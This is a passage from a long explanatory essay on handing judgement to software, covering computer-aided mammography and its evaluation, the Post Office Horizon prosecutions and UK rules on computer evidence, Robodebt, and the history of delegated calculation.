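R2 Technology, a Californian company, sold the program as part of a machine called the ImageChecker M1000. *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography* (Hardin, 1999) describes how it worked. A technician fed the film into a laser scanner, and the program searched the digital image for two signs of cancer. It put a triangle wherever three or more bright specks, possible calcium deposits, lay within about 2.5 millimetres of each other. It put an asterisk on suspicious masses, which it recognised with a neural network trained on hundreds of mammograms. The technique became known as computer-aided detection, or CAD.

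The radiologist was supposed to read the film first, then look at the computer's marks and recheck any area that might have escaped notice. Clinics therefore delegated the second look to the computer, while the radiologist still decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

At a public FDA workshop (1996), the Chicago radiologist Robert Schmidt estimated that radiologists miss 30% of the breast cancers present on mammograms. He said a second human reader could find up to 15% more cancers, but only about 5% of American practices used one. R2's ImageChecker, a workstation for computer-aided reading, listed at $179,500. Edward Sickles, who ran breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, called it "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist" in Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998).

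### The evidence for approval

The FDA approved the device on 26 June 1998, according to its *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. The FDA (1998) stated that the device raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. The data came from the manufacturer's own studies of more than 40,000 mammograms.

*Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) examined 427 earlier mammograms of women whose cancer had shown up at a later screening. Panels of radiologists reviewed the films blind and judged that 115 of them should have led to a recall. The detection software marked the cancer in 89 of those 115, or 77%, so the study concluded that the software "could have potentially" cut missed cancers by 77%.

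That figure assumes that a radiologist would have acted on every correct mark. The study also found that 14 radiologists recalled 8.3% of women before they had the software and 7.6% afterwards, which suggested that the marks did not cause false alarms. The similar rates could equally mean that the marks seldom changed the radiologists' decisions.

The claimed benefit kept changing. In 1999 R2 told Hardin that the device could find another 12,800 cancers for every 100,000 that screening detected. A later version of the claim raised this to 30,500. In February 2002 the FDA approved a more careful claim, reproduced in beudamed's *P970058 S012*, that the device could lead to earlier detection of up to 23.4% of the cancers found in women who had had a mammogram 9 to 24 months earlier.

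In an early study of real screening, a breast centre in Plano, Texas, screened 12,860 women in a year and found 20% more cancers with the software, according to AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can’t escape CAD-enhanced mammography*. The radiologist recorded an opinion without the software and another immediately afterwards with it. But a radiologist who knows the software will be used next may read less carefully the first time, and the software would then get credit for cancers the radiologist would normally have caught.

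### How payment spread it

In 2001 radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Then Congress required Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to pay for it. AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003) gives the fee as $19.13 per examination from March 2003, up from a little under $18 the year before. At that rate a clinic could recover the machine's 1998 list price after about 9,400 mammograms, not counting running costs. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

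Clinics received the same fee whether or not the software helped. A clinic that bought the machine therefore had a steady income from it and no financial reason to find out how it affected patients.

### The studies of ordinary practice

In April 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published results from 43 clinics in three states. According to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, the data covered more than 222,000 women screened between 1998 and 2002, of whom 2,351 were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. Seven of the clinics had started using CAD during the study, so the team could compare those clinics' results before and after.

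*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) had far more data on the software itself. It compared 495,818 examinations that radiologists read with CAD to 129,807 read without it, from 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009.

Both studies measured sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of cancers diagnosed within about a year that the radiologist had flagged, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist cleared. The recall rate is the share of all examinations that led to a request for more tests or another positive finding.

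| | Fenton's seven clinics, before CAD | The same clinics, with CAD | Lehman and colleagues, without CAD | Lehman and colleagues, with CAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |

Chance could easily explain the rise in sensitivity in Fenton's clinics, but not the extra recalls. Biopsies also rose by about 20%. The team estimated that for each additional cancer the software found, clinics would recall 157 women and perform biopsies on 15 of them.

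There were fair objections to this study. Only 156 of the cancers were in women screened with CAD, the radiologists were new to the software, and they were reading film, which digital images were about to replace. Fenton's larger follow-up covered 1.6 million mammograms up to 2006. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity fell by only half a percentage point in the clinics that adopted CAD, and that sensitivity did not change. Lehman and colleagues used only digital images, and their results did not change when they left out each radiologist's first year with the software. The better data therefore showed less harm than Fenton first reported, but still no benefit.

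Lehman and colleagues also found a worse result. Among 107 radiologists who sometimes used CAD, sensitivity was 89.6% without it and 83.3% with it. They advise caution because this was a subgroup and clinics may have used CAD on harder cases.

### Why the tests had promised more

Evaluators in a blinded study could judge MYCIN's prescriptions separately from any doctor's response to them, but a computer-aided detection (CAD) mark on a mammogram has an effect only if a radiologist acts on it, and most marks were wrong. In the most optimistic case that Lehman and colleagues consider, CAD finds 20% more cancers, or about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To find that cancer, the radiologist would have to pick out one useful mark from 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. A radiologist who learns that nearly every mark is a false alarm will tend to dismiss the useful one too.

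The tests also contained a far higher share of cancers than ordinary screening, where about 5 women in 1,000 have cancer. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, of which 31 had cancer. With the software, they flagged 42.1% of the cancers instead of 32.2%, and 23.9% of the healthy cases instead of 16.9%, or about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer. If the same changes applied to 10,000 women in ordinary screening, 50 of them with cancer, radiologists would find about 5 more cancers and recall about 700 more healthy women, or 140 for each extra cancer. Fenton's team estimated a similar ratio from real clinics.

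The software could also make radiologists worse at finding cancers it had missed. Patient Care Online describes a study in which radiologists found 63.2% of the cancers that appeared within a year when they read without CAD, and 62% when they read with it. They found about the same share of the cancers the software marked (82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it), but their share of those it didn't mark fell from 37.4% to 30.1%. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, in this case the absence of a mark, with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants.

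If radiologists had followed the approved procedure exactly, this should not have happened. A radiologist who reads the film thoroughly before looking at the software's marks can add a recall but has no reason to drop one. Either some radiologists read less thoroughly because the software would check the film after them, or they dismissed a suspicious area because the software hadn't marked it. A test that counts how many cancers the software marks can't detect either problem.

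People had warned the FDA about this before it approved the device. At the 1996 workshop, Paul Krieger, from a clinical laboratory company, said that software for reading cervical smears might make staff complacent, and that marketing would create pressure to adopt it before complete data were available. David Zahniser, from a manufacturer, pointed out that including too many cases of disease in a trial could affect how vigilant the participants were. The FDA's summary also records the view that a system that only aids diagnosis should not have to meet the same standards as one that makes the diagnosis itself. This view assumes that the person receiving the aid will keep working as before.

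### The Swedish trial

A Swedish trial of newer AI avoided most of these problems. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women attending routine screening to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard in Sweden. In the other group, the AI marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The trial therefore tested the AI and the radiologists together, including any effect the AI had on the radiologists' attention.

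Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Specificity was 98.5% in both, so the extra cancers did not come at the price of more false alarms. (These sensitivities look lower than the American ones partly because the Swedish researchers counted missed cancers for up to two years instead of one.)

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a reduction of 12%. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues did show, as they had set out to, that AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse than reading by two radiologists.

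The number of interval cancers is a stronger test than the number of cancers detected, because finding more cancers is not always useful. Some grow so slowly that the next screening would have caught them in time, and some would never have caused harm. In Lehman and colleagues' data, CAD increased detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, from 0.9 to 1.2 per 1,000, while detection of invasive cancer stayed about the same. Interval cancers surface before the next screening, so a method that finds dangerous cancers earlier should reduce their number.

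Based on the Swedish percentages, screening found roughly 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. But the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93. Chance may explain part of the gap between 76 and 11, and the next screening may have found many of the other additional cancers. Two results are encouraging signs that the AI was finding cancers that matter. Sensitivity was higher with AI for invasive cancers but not for those in situ, and the AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), although these numbers are too small to be conclusive.

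Counting interval cancers takes years because researchers have to wait for them to appear. Women joined the trial between April 2021 and December 2022. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* notes that most Swedish women are invited for screening every 18 months to two years, so follow-up ended around the end of 2024. The results appeared in January 2026. Interval cancers are also rare, so if AI does reduce them by 12%, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

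### Who could have checked sooner

Fenton's first study came eight years and nine months after the approval of the ImageChecker. Some of that delay was unavoidable, since clinics had to install the machines, screen enough women and wait a year to see who had cancer. Fenton's team calculated that measuring sensitivity reliably would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD, far more than one clinic could collect.

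R2 had raised $11 million in May 1998, so it had some money for research, but it already had its approval, and a large study might have hurt sales. The FDA approved a protocol for a post-approval study in February 1999, according to beudamed's *P970058 S003*, but Medicare paid for the software without waiting for proof that it worked in ordinary clinics. Insurers had the money to check and the strongest reason to, because CAD was costing Americans more than $400 million a year by 2015, but the law required Medicare to cover it.

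The National Cancer Institute, a government research agency, funded most of the checking. It paid for registries that linked mammograms to later cancer diagnoses, which Fenton's and Lehman's teams both used. The Swedish trial also relied on public and charitable funders.

General reliance on CAD in the United States began between 2002 and 2008, and by 2012 radiologists at the clinics in the registries were using it on 83% of screening mammograms. The 2007 study included too few cancers to be an adequate check, so the lag is better measured to 2015, which makes it between seven and thirteen years. Even then, checking was not routine and depended on somebody funding a research project each time. Fenton responded to the 2015 results with a commentary calling for Medicare to stop paying for CAD, which The Hospitalist adapted as *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

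## Accounting software as evidence in court: the Post Office Horizon case

Fenton's team could check mammogram software because public registries recorded which women later had cancer. Subpostmasters, who run British post offices under contract, had no similar public record when the Post Office accused them of losing or stealing its money. The accusations were based on figures from Horizon, an accounting program, and the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records that could have shown the figures were wrong. Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

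### How Horizon kept a branch's accounts

The Post Office began installing Horizon in 1999. Staff entered every sale, bill payment and pension, and Horizon kept a running total of the cash and stock that the branch should hold. If a branch opened with £10,000 in cash, took £300 for stamps and paid out £500 in pensions, the cash total would be £9,800. The subpostmaster then counted the cash, and a count of £9,500 meant a shortfall of £300.

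If a branch's cash was £300 short of the total in Horizon, somebody might have stolen the money, handed a customer too much or typed a wrong amount, or the total itself might have been wrong. Anyone in the branch could recount the cash, but the total came from the software, and the shortfall looked the same whatever had caused it.

At the end of each accounting period, weekly at first and later monthly, subpostmasters had to declare their cash and settle any difference before they could start the next period. They could cover a shortfall with their own money or accept it as a debt to the Post Office. Horizon had no button for disputing a shortfall, so anyone who wanted to do so had to phone a helpline. Some people who could neither pay nor explain the loss declared that the missing cash was there. This kept the branch open, but it was false accounting, a crime.

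### One delivery, recorded four times

The clearest example of a false shortfall is the Dalmellington bug, named after a Scottish village and described in the High Court's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6)* (2019). Some subpostmasters also ran a part-time service in a nearby village and took cash there in a sealed pouch. In October 2015 the Dalmellington subpostmaster scanned in a pouch containing £8,000 and pressed Enter. The screen did not clear, so the subpostmaster pressed Enter again, and each press recorded another delivery.

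| Times Enter was pressed | Cash that had arrived | Cash recorded by Horizon | Apparent shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | £8,000 | £8,000 | £0 |
| 2 | £8,000 | £16,000 | £8,000 |
| 3 | £8,000 | £24,000 | £16,000 |
| 4 | £8,000 | £32,000 | £24,000 |

A pouch can only arrive once, so the program could have caught the error by rejecting a barcode it had already accepted. Fujitsu searched its records and found more than a hundred such duplicates over the previous five years. In nearly all of them, somebody had corrected the accounts at the time, because the branch noticed or Post Office staff compared what one branch had sent with what the other had received. Worden and Emery's *Charteris Foundation Report*, an assessment of Horizon written for the Post Office in the later litigation, lists this kind of reconciliation among the system's features. This safeguard worked only if somebody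 compared the two records and believed the right one.

Another fault made a branch's screen disagree with the central accounts. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) calls it the receipts and payments mismatch bug and dates most incidents to between August and October 2010, soon after a new version called Horizon Online was introduced. For example, if a branch was £500 short at the end of the accounting period, and the subpostmaster cancelled the closing procedure but carried on in the same session, the £500 shortfall disappeared from the screen but stayed in the central accounts. The branch seemed to balance, but the Post Office could ask for the money later.

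Post Office and Fujitsu staff met about this bug that autumn. According to their notes, which came out years later, it had so far affected about 40 branches and £20,000. The staff worried that branches would lose confidence in Horizon if they heard of the bug, and that it might affect court cases in which subpostmasters were disputing Horizon's data. One option was for Fujitsu to write a correcting entry into each branch's accounts. The staff acknowledged that doing this without telling the branch raised a moral problem.

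### Records the accused could not read

A branch could look up its transactions for only a few weeks afterwards. Fujitsu held the full audit record, and its contract with the Post Office limited how many extracts the Post Office could request each year without paying more. Fujitsu also kept a log of known errors, which most subpostmasters had never heard of.

Even an extract from Horizon's logs could mislead. In 2013 Helen Rose, a Post Office analyst, looked into a disputed phone-bill payment of £76.09 at a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire. The standard log seemed to show that the subpostmaster had reversed the payment, but Fujitsu's fuller data showed that Horizon had reversed it automatically after losing its connection. Rose warned that the logs the Post Office normally used, including in court, did not clearly show which entries were automatic.

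Fujitsu staff could also add transactions to a branch's accounts remotely, and in the original version of Horizon some of these could look as if the branch had entered them. The Post Office denied for years that this was possible.

When Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, was prosecuted, her defence asked for information about Horizon's faults, but its expert never got the access he wanted. In October 2010, within weeks of the meeting about the mismatch bug, a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sent her to prison. The mismatch bug could not explain her losses, because it was in Horizon Online and she had used the older version. But the prosecution was asking the jury to trust Horizon's figures, and nobody told the jurors that Fujitsu had just found a fault that corrupted branch accounts.

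### Section 69 and why Parliament repealed it

Ten years earlier, the prosecution would first have had to offer some proof that the computer worked. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a computer-produced document inadmissible as evidence of what it stated unless it met two conditions. According to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the first was that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use had made the statement inaccurate. The second was that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

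In 1997 the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended, for good reasons, repealing section 69 without replacing it. It thought most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by people entering wrong data, which the section did little to prevent. Computers were becoming so interconnected that hardly anyone could vouch for a whole system. A party who needed a printout from another organisation's computer might have no way to prove how that computer had been running. The rule was also inconsistent, because it covered a printout offered as evidence but not one that an expert had used to form an opinion.

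The courts had already made the test for computer evidence easy to pass. In a shoplifting case in the early 1990s, the prosecution used till records to show that nobody had paid for the goods. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that a store detective could testify that the tills and the central computer had been working, even though she was not a computer specialist. In 1997, the Lords restored a drink-driving conviction that a lower court had overturned because the clock in the breath-testing machine was wrong, although the clock had no effect on the alcohol reading.

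Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and from 2000 the courts applied a common-law presumption that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence that it had not. If a defendant produced such evidence, the prosecution had to prove that the computer was reliable. The Law Commission took the presumption from an older rule about mechanical instruments. Under that rule, the prosecution in a speeding case, for example, need not begin by proving that a watch was accurate.

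Section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters anyway. After its repeal, Fujitsu employees who gave statements for the Post Office kept using very similar wording, saying that the system had been operating properly at all material times. One of them used it again in a statement for the 2019 trial, and the judge in High Court (2019) criticised him for denying that there was a standard Fujitsu line. A witness could sign such a statement after checking that an extract had been copied correctly, without testing whether the accounts in it were right.

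The presumption also made matters worse because the cases that reach court are not a random sample of a computer's results, so a computer that is usually right can still be wrong in many of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month for ten years, and Horizon gives a seriously wrong answer only once in 10,000 times. That makes 1.44 million monthly results and 144 false shortfalls. If real thefts cause another 432, prosecutors see only the 576 shortfalls, and a quarter of the subpostmasters with serious shortfalls are innocent, although the software is right 99.99% of the time.

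### How the errors came to light

The trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, and Alan Bates, who had lost his branch after disputing shortfalls, organised others into a campaign group. Helpline staff or investigators had told many of them that nobody else was having problems. In 2012 the Post Office hired Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, whose interim report the next year described two bugs that had affected 76 branches.

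That month Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, told it that Gareth Jenkins, the Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence against Misra and others, had known about these bugs and failed to disclose them. Prosecutions largely stopped, but the Post Office did not pass Clarke's advice on to everyone it had already convicted.

A thorough check came only when Bates and 554 others sued. The lawsuit gave their expert, Jason Coyne, access to Fujitsu's error log and thousands of its internal fault reports. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its successor, at least until 2017, still had a significant number of bugs. It found a material risk that either version had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The judge, Peter Fraser, compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. The claimants had needed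 an outside investor to pay for the case, and most of their £57.75 million settlement went on the costs of the case.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, but hundreds of people had not appealed. In May 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of overturning the remaining convictions by statute. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act covered England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own law. Ministers accepted that the Act might clear some people who had stolen. After so many years, and with the accounts in doubt, courts could not quickly tell those people from the innocent.

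The Act left out cases brought by the Department for Work and Pensions, which prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefits fraud with support from the Post Office. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported complaints in July about how slowly the department was reviewing these cases. Some earlier convictions also rest on Capture, a program that branches used before Horizon.

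### The software and the people who used it

People made the accusations, based on wrong totals from Horizon. A wrong total could have led instead to a phone call, a search of the audit record and a correction, as it did with most of the duplicated pouches.

The Post Office often treated a shortfall in Horizon's accounts as proof of a loss. It investigated subpostmasters and brought most of the prosecutions itself, although it was also the supposed victim and stood to recover the money. In many cases it had no evidence of theft apart from the shortfall, and nobody had traced where the cash had supposedly gone. Some defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office offered to drop the more serious charge of theft. The Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall in unreliable accounts as a certain loss.

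In July 2025 the public inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report. He found that some Post Office employees, senior and less senior, knew or at least should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office kept up the fiction that its data was always accurate. He also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of what happened to them.

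Some lawyers blame the scandal on failures of disclosure rather than on the law on computer evidence. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and if the Post Office had done so, defendants could have rebutted the presumption that Horizon was working properly. This argument largely holds for the cases after Fujitsu had logged a relevant fault. But prosecutors can't disclose a fault that nobody has found, and the multiple-delivery bug was in Horizon Online for about five years before the Dalmellington case exposed it. The presumption also gave the Post Office less reason to look for faults, because it didn't need to investigate the software to complete its case.

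### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar harm, although its software had no comparable bug. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to find people who had supposedly received too much welfare. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records covered whole years, so the program divided each person's annual income by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she appears to owe money even though she reported her income correctly.

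Before Robodebt, staff sometimes used averages, but they also looked into mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Robodebt removed most of that work and required recipients to prove their fortnightly earnings, sometimes from years earlier. If they did not answer, or no longer had their payslips, the program used the average.

In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in court that an average alone could not establish a debt. A Federal Court judge later said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

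The program divided correctly and would have passed a test of whether its code met the specification, because the mistake was in the rule that officials had chosen. Comparing a sample of the debts with real payslips would have exposed the mistake.

### Where reform stands in 2026

The British government opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. It wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector, but not evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The line is hard to draw, and the government put breathalyser readouts in the second group even though a breathalyser calculates its result from a sensor.

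PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, proposed three levels of scrutiny instead of a single dividing line. Complex probabilistic systems would get the most scrutiny, semi-automated tools less, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules the least. A court could then accept a breathalyser of an approved type without much argument but question an accounting system or an AI model more closely. The project also proposed moving the burden of proof to the prosecution.

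In February 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed restoring section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill. The law-reform charity JUSTICE supported the proposal in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, agreed that the presumption could create "an enormous obstacle for defendants", but warned that the old rule would now apply to text messages, emails and medical records, and could bring the criminal courts to a standstill (Parallel Parliament, *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*).

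Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a narrower amendment on 10 March, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). It would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. To admit any other computer evidence, the court would have had to be reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the subpostmasters, pointed out that France, Germany and India all require more proof than Britain does and that their criminal courts still function.

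In her reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026* (2026), Levitt said that the prosecution relies on some computer evidence in an estimated 90% of criminal cases. If prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, she argued, good defence lawyers would insist that they do so. A rape case might depend on messages sent through a foreign social media company, which British police cannot compel to certify its systems. She also said that the call for evidence had produced no agreement on a solution, or even on whether there was a problem.

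Her worry about delay is serious, though the March amendment partly addressed it by exempting unchallenged evidence. Baroness Kidron asked how defendants can show that a system went wrong if they have no proper access to it, a difficulty that applies to any version of the law.

Instead of a statute, Levitt offered a change in court rules, which are quicker to make and easier to amend. The government would ask the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for criminal courts, to add safeguards and fuller disclosure where computer-generated evidence could decide an issue. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment on that basis, and the bill became law in the spring without it.

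The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that it discussed the potentially severe consequences of requiring proof in every case, and approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the amendments as rules to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence. That sounds narrower than what Levitt had promised. One of the existing conditions, in section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, requires proof that any information a person supplied to a machine was accurate. At Dalmellington the amount on the pouch was accurate, but the software recorded it four times.

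The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not change the treatment of computer evidence. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee made them on 29 June, with changes on matters from stalking orders to costs. When most of the rules came into force on 5 October, courts still presumed that computers work correctly.

Courts relied on Horizon from about 2000, but it was not adequately tested until the 2019 trial, a lag of about 19 years. The lag for computer evidence in general is longer and has not ended. English criminal courts have accepted such evidence without routine proof of its reliability since 2000, and by October 2026 no routine check had replaced the weak one that Parliament repealed.

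## Which tasks were handed over and which were kept

In the Horizon cases the courts accepted a program's totals, but juries still decided who was guilty and judges still chose the sentence. There are at least four possible reasons why some mental tasks, such as adding up accounts, went to machines before others: clerks already did them by simple rules, there was more of the work than people could do, officials wanted decisions that looked impartial, or the results were easy to check.

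### Work already reduced to rules

Babbage made the economic case for the first reason in 1832, in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*. He calculated that ten people, each doing one or two steps, could make a pound of pins for about 13 pence. If the best-paid man did every step equally fast, the same pins would cost 46 pence, because the manufacturer would have to pay him a skilled wage even for work a child could do. Babbage thought the saving was just as large in mental work. Prony had kept his mathematicians away from the routine sums, and nine-tenths of the people who did those sums knew only addition and subtraction. Babbage called their labour almost mechanical and expected an engine to replace all of them.

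Machines eventually took over work that managers had divided up in this way. *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (Daston, 2017) describes how one man used to calculate the daily times at which the Moon crosses the meridian for the *Nautical Almanac*, delivering the pages four or five months later. When Comrie brought in machines, he split the job among six or seven people, with 100 to 120 sets of instructions. Georges Bolle, who ran the accounts of a French railway, described the principle as "First organize, then mechanize". The usual motive was to save money. The almanac's new methods were at least 20% cheaper, partly because the office replaced well-paid human computers who worked at home with young women on low wages.

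Dividing the work did not by itself lead to the use of machines. In 1838 Airy had teenagers at Greenwich calculating on printed forms that set out every step, yet he rejected Babbage's engine. The first commercially successful calculating machine, the Arithmometer, dates from 1820, but its maker had sold only about 500 by 1865. By 1910 around 18,000 were in use. Daston explains that early calculating machines were expensive, hard to build and unreliable.

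This explanation fits the almanac and also Horizon, which took over sums that clerks had always done. It doesn't fit parole or credit, because Burgess and the developers of credit scores worked from the records of earlier prisoners and borrowers, not from rules that parole boards and loan officers followed. Nor does it fit the mammogram software, which learned to recognise masses from examples, so nobody had to break the radiologist's work into steps first. The explanation fails in another way at Digital, where the technical editors' work was skilled and conventional programs had failed at it.

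### More work than people could do

Prony turned to the division of labour because he realised that, even with three or four capable assistants, he would not live long enough to finish his tables. Appel and Haken had too many colourings to check by hand, and credit-card issuers had too many applications to read.

Many high-volume tasks stayed with people. Doctors have always had many patients to diagnose, but the diagnostic program MYCIN was never used on a ward. American clinics had too few radiologists to give most mammograms a second reading, but few clinics used software for it until Medicare paid them to. A shortage of labour makes people want a machine, but they may still not buy one.

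Machines could also need more labour at first. In 1928 Comrie estimated that using punched cards for one part of the almanac would cost about £607, including wages for extra staff, while the old methods cost £500 a year. He justified the expense by the speed and accuracy he expected later.

### Decisions that look impartial

The historian Theodore Porter offers a different explanation in his book *Trust in Numbers*. He argues that officials and professionals adopt fixed rules of calculation when outsiders don't trust their judgement. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, gives the example of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the Corps to show that a flood-control project's benefits would exceed its costs. Railways and power companies, which disliked the competition, then attacked the Corps's figures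 in Congress. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and a rival agency measured benefits differently and reached contradictory answers about which of them should build a dam. The fight lasted more than ten years and helped persuade the government that all agencies needed the same method.

None of this required a computer. The engineers were delegating to a formula, as Illinois did with Burgess's points.

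Porter's explanation fits credit scoring well, because lenders wanted consistent decisions they could defend to customers. Scores also gave head office more control over its branches, much as Porter says standardised tests gave school principals more authority over teachers. The explanation fits parole less well, because Schuessler found only one state that used prediction tables continuously, even though a board that frees a man who then commits a crime is an obvious target for distrust. It does not explain navigation, because a sailor who looked up the Moon's distance wanted to know where the ship was and had nobody to convince.

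Accuracy alone did not decide which tasks were handed over. Clinicians mostly went on using their own judgement, even though Meehl's readers knew from 1954 that formulas usually predicted at least as well as clinicians did. In Porter's view, a profession with enough standing can refuse to use formulas.

After several insurance companies failed in Victorian Britain, Parliament asked actuaries for an objective way to tell which others were sound. *book review trust in numbers* (2024), a blog post on Porter's book, recounts that the leading actuaries said no such procedure was possible and warned that uniform rules might produce "uniform errors", with every company making the same mistake. The actuaries, who got their way, also had an interest in being left alone. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust*, they wanted regulators to settle matters with them privately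 to avoid alarming the public, which would have left outsiders with nothing to check.

American accountants made much the same argument in the 1920s and 1930s and lost. They had to set up their own standards board to stop a government agency from dictating everything to them. Both professions judged whether a company's finances were sound, so the task itself can hardly explain why only one kept its discretion. The comparison isn't perfect, since the Americans were arguing decades later and regulators feared that investors would lose confidence in company accounts. Doctors ended up somewhere in between, since they kept diagnosis but regulators required statistical tests of new drugs.

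Other refusals had little to do with professional standing. The Swedish Academy objected to the cost of a difference engine, and MYCIN's developers retired its rules themselves.

### Did people start with answers they could check?

Logarithms were easy to check, while credit scores and Horizon's totals were not. It is tempting to conclude that people first delegated tasks with checkable answers and later moved on to tasks without them. The dates of general reliance don't support this very well:

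| When people came to rely on it | Delegated result | How somebody could check a single result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1630s | Logarithms | Recalculate it at any time |
| 1767 | Lunar distances | Recalculate it at any time |
| Mid-1930s | Parole risk in Illinois | Wait up to five years, if the board released the man |
| Mid-1930s | Moon positions from punched cards | Take differences at once |
| Late 1970s | Credit risk | Wait about two years, if the lender made the loan |
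| About 1977 | Colourings in the four-colour proof | Write another program |
| 1980 | Layouts of computer parts | Have an expert look before assembly |
| 2000 | Post office branch accounts | Search records that the branch did not hold |
| 2002–2008 | Marks on mammograms | Order more tests, or wait a year or more |
| 2026 | AI proofs written in Lean | Run a proof checker, usually within a day |

(For parole and credit, even the outcome of one case says little about whether the formula was right.)

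The range of delegated tasks has grown, but people have kept handing over checkable ones as well. Insurers were already delegating prediction in the 1820s, when they set premiums from life tables, which take decades to prove right or wrong. Illinois began predicting parole violations at about the time the almanac mechanised its Moon calculations. XCON's layouts were far easier to check than the credit scores that came before them, and the newest results in the table are among the easiest to check.

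Ten cases can't establish a trend. Most of them are well documented because the result was famous or something went wrong, and many office programs that worked without trouble left no such record.

Ease of checking was probably not the reason for delegating logarithms, since compilers reprinted Vlacq's tables for two centuries without repeating his calculations. It clearly mattered in two other cases. Digital could use XCON while it got roughly a quarter of orders wrong, because an editor looked at every diagram. Mathematicians could not have accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that ran to more than 250,000 pages without a proof checker.

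### Tasks that people ought to keep

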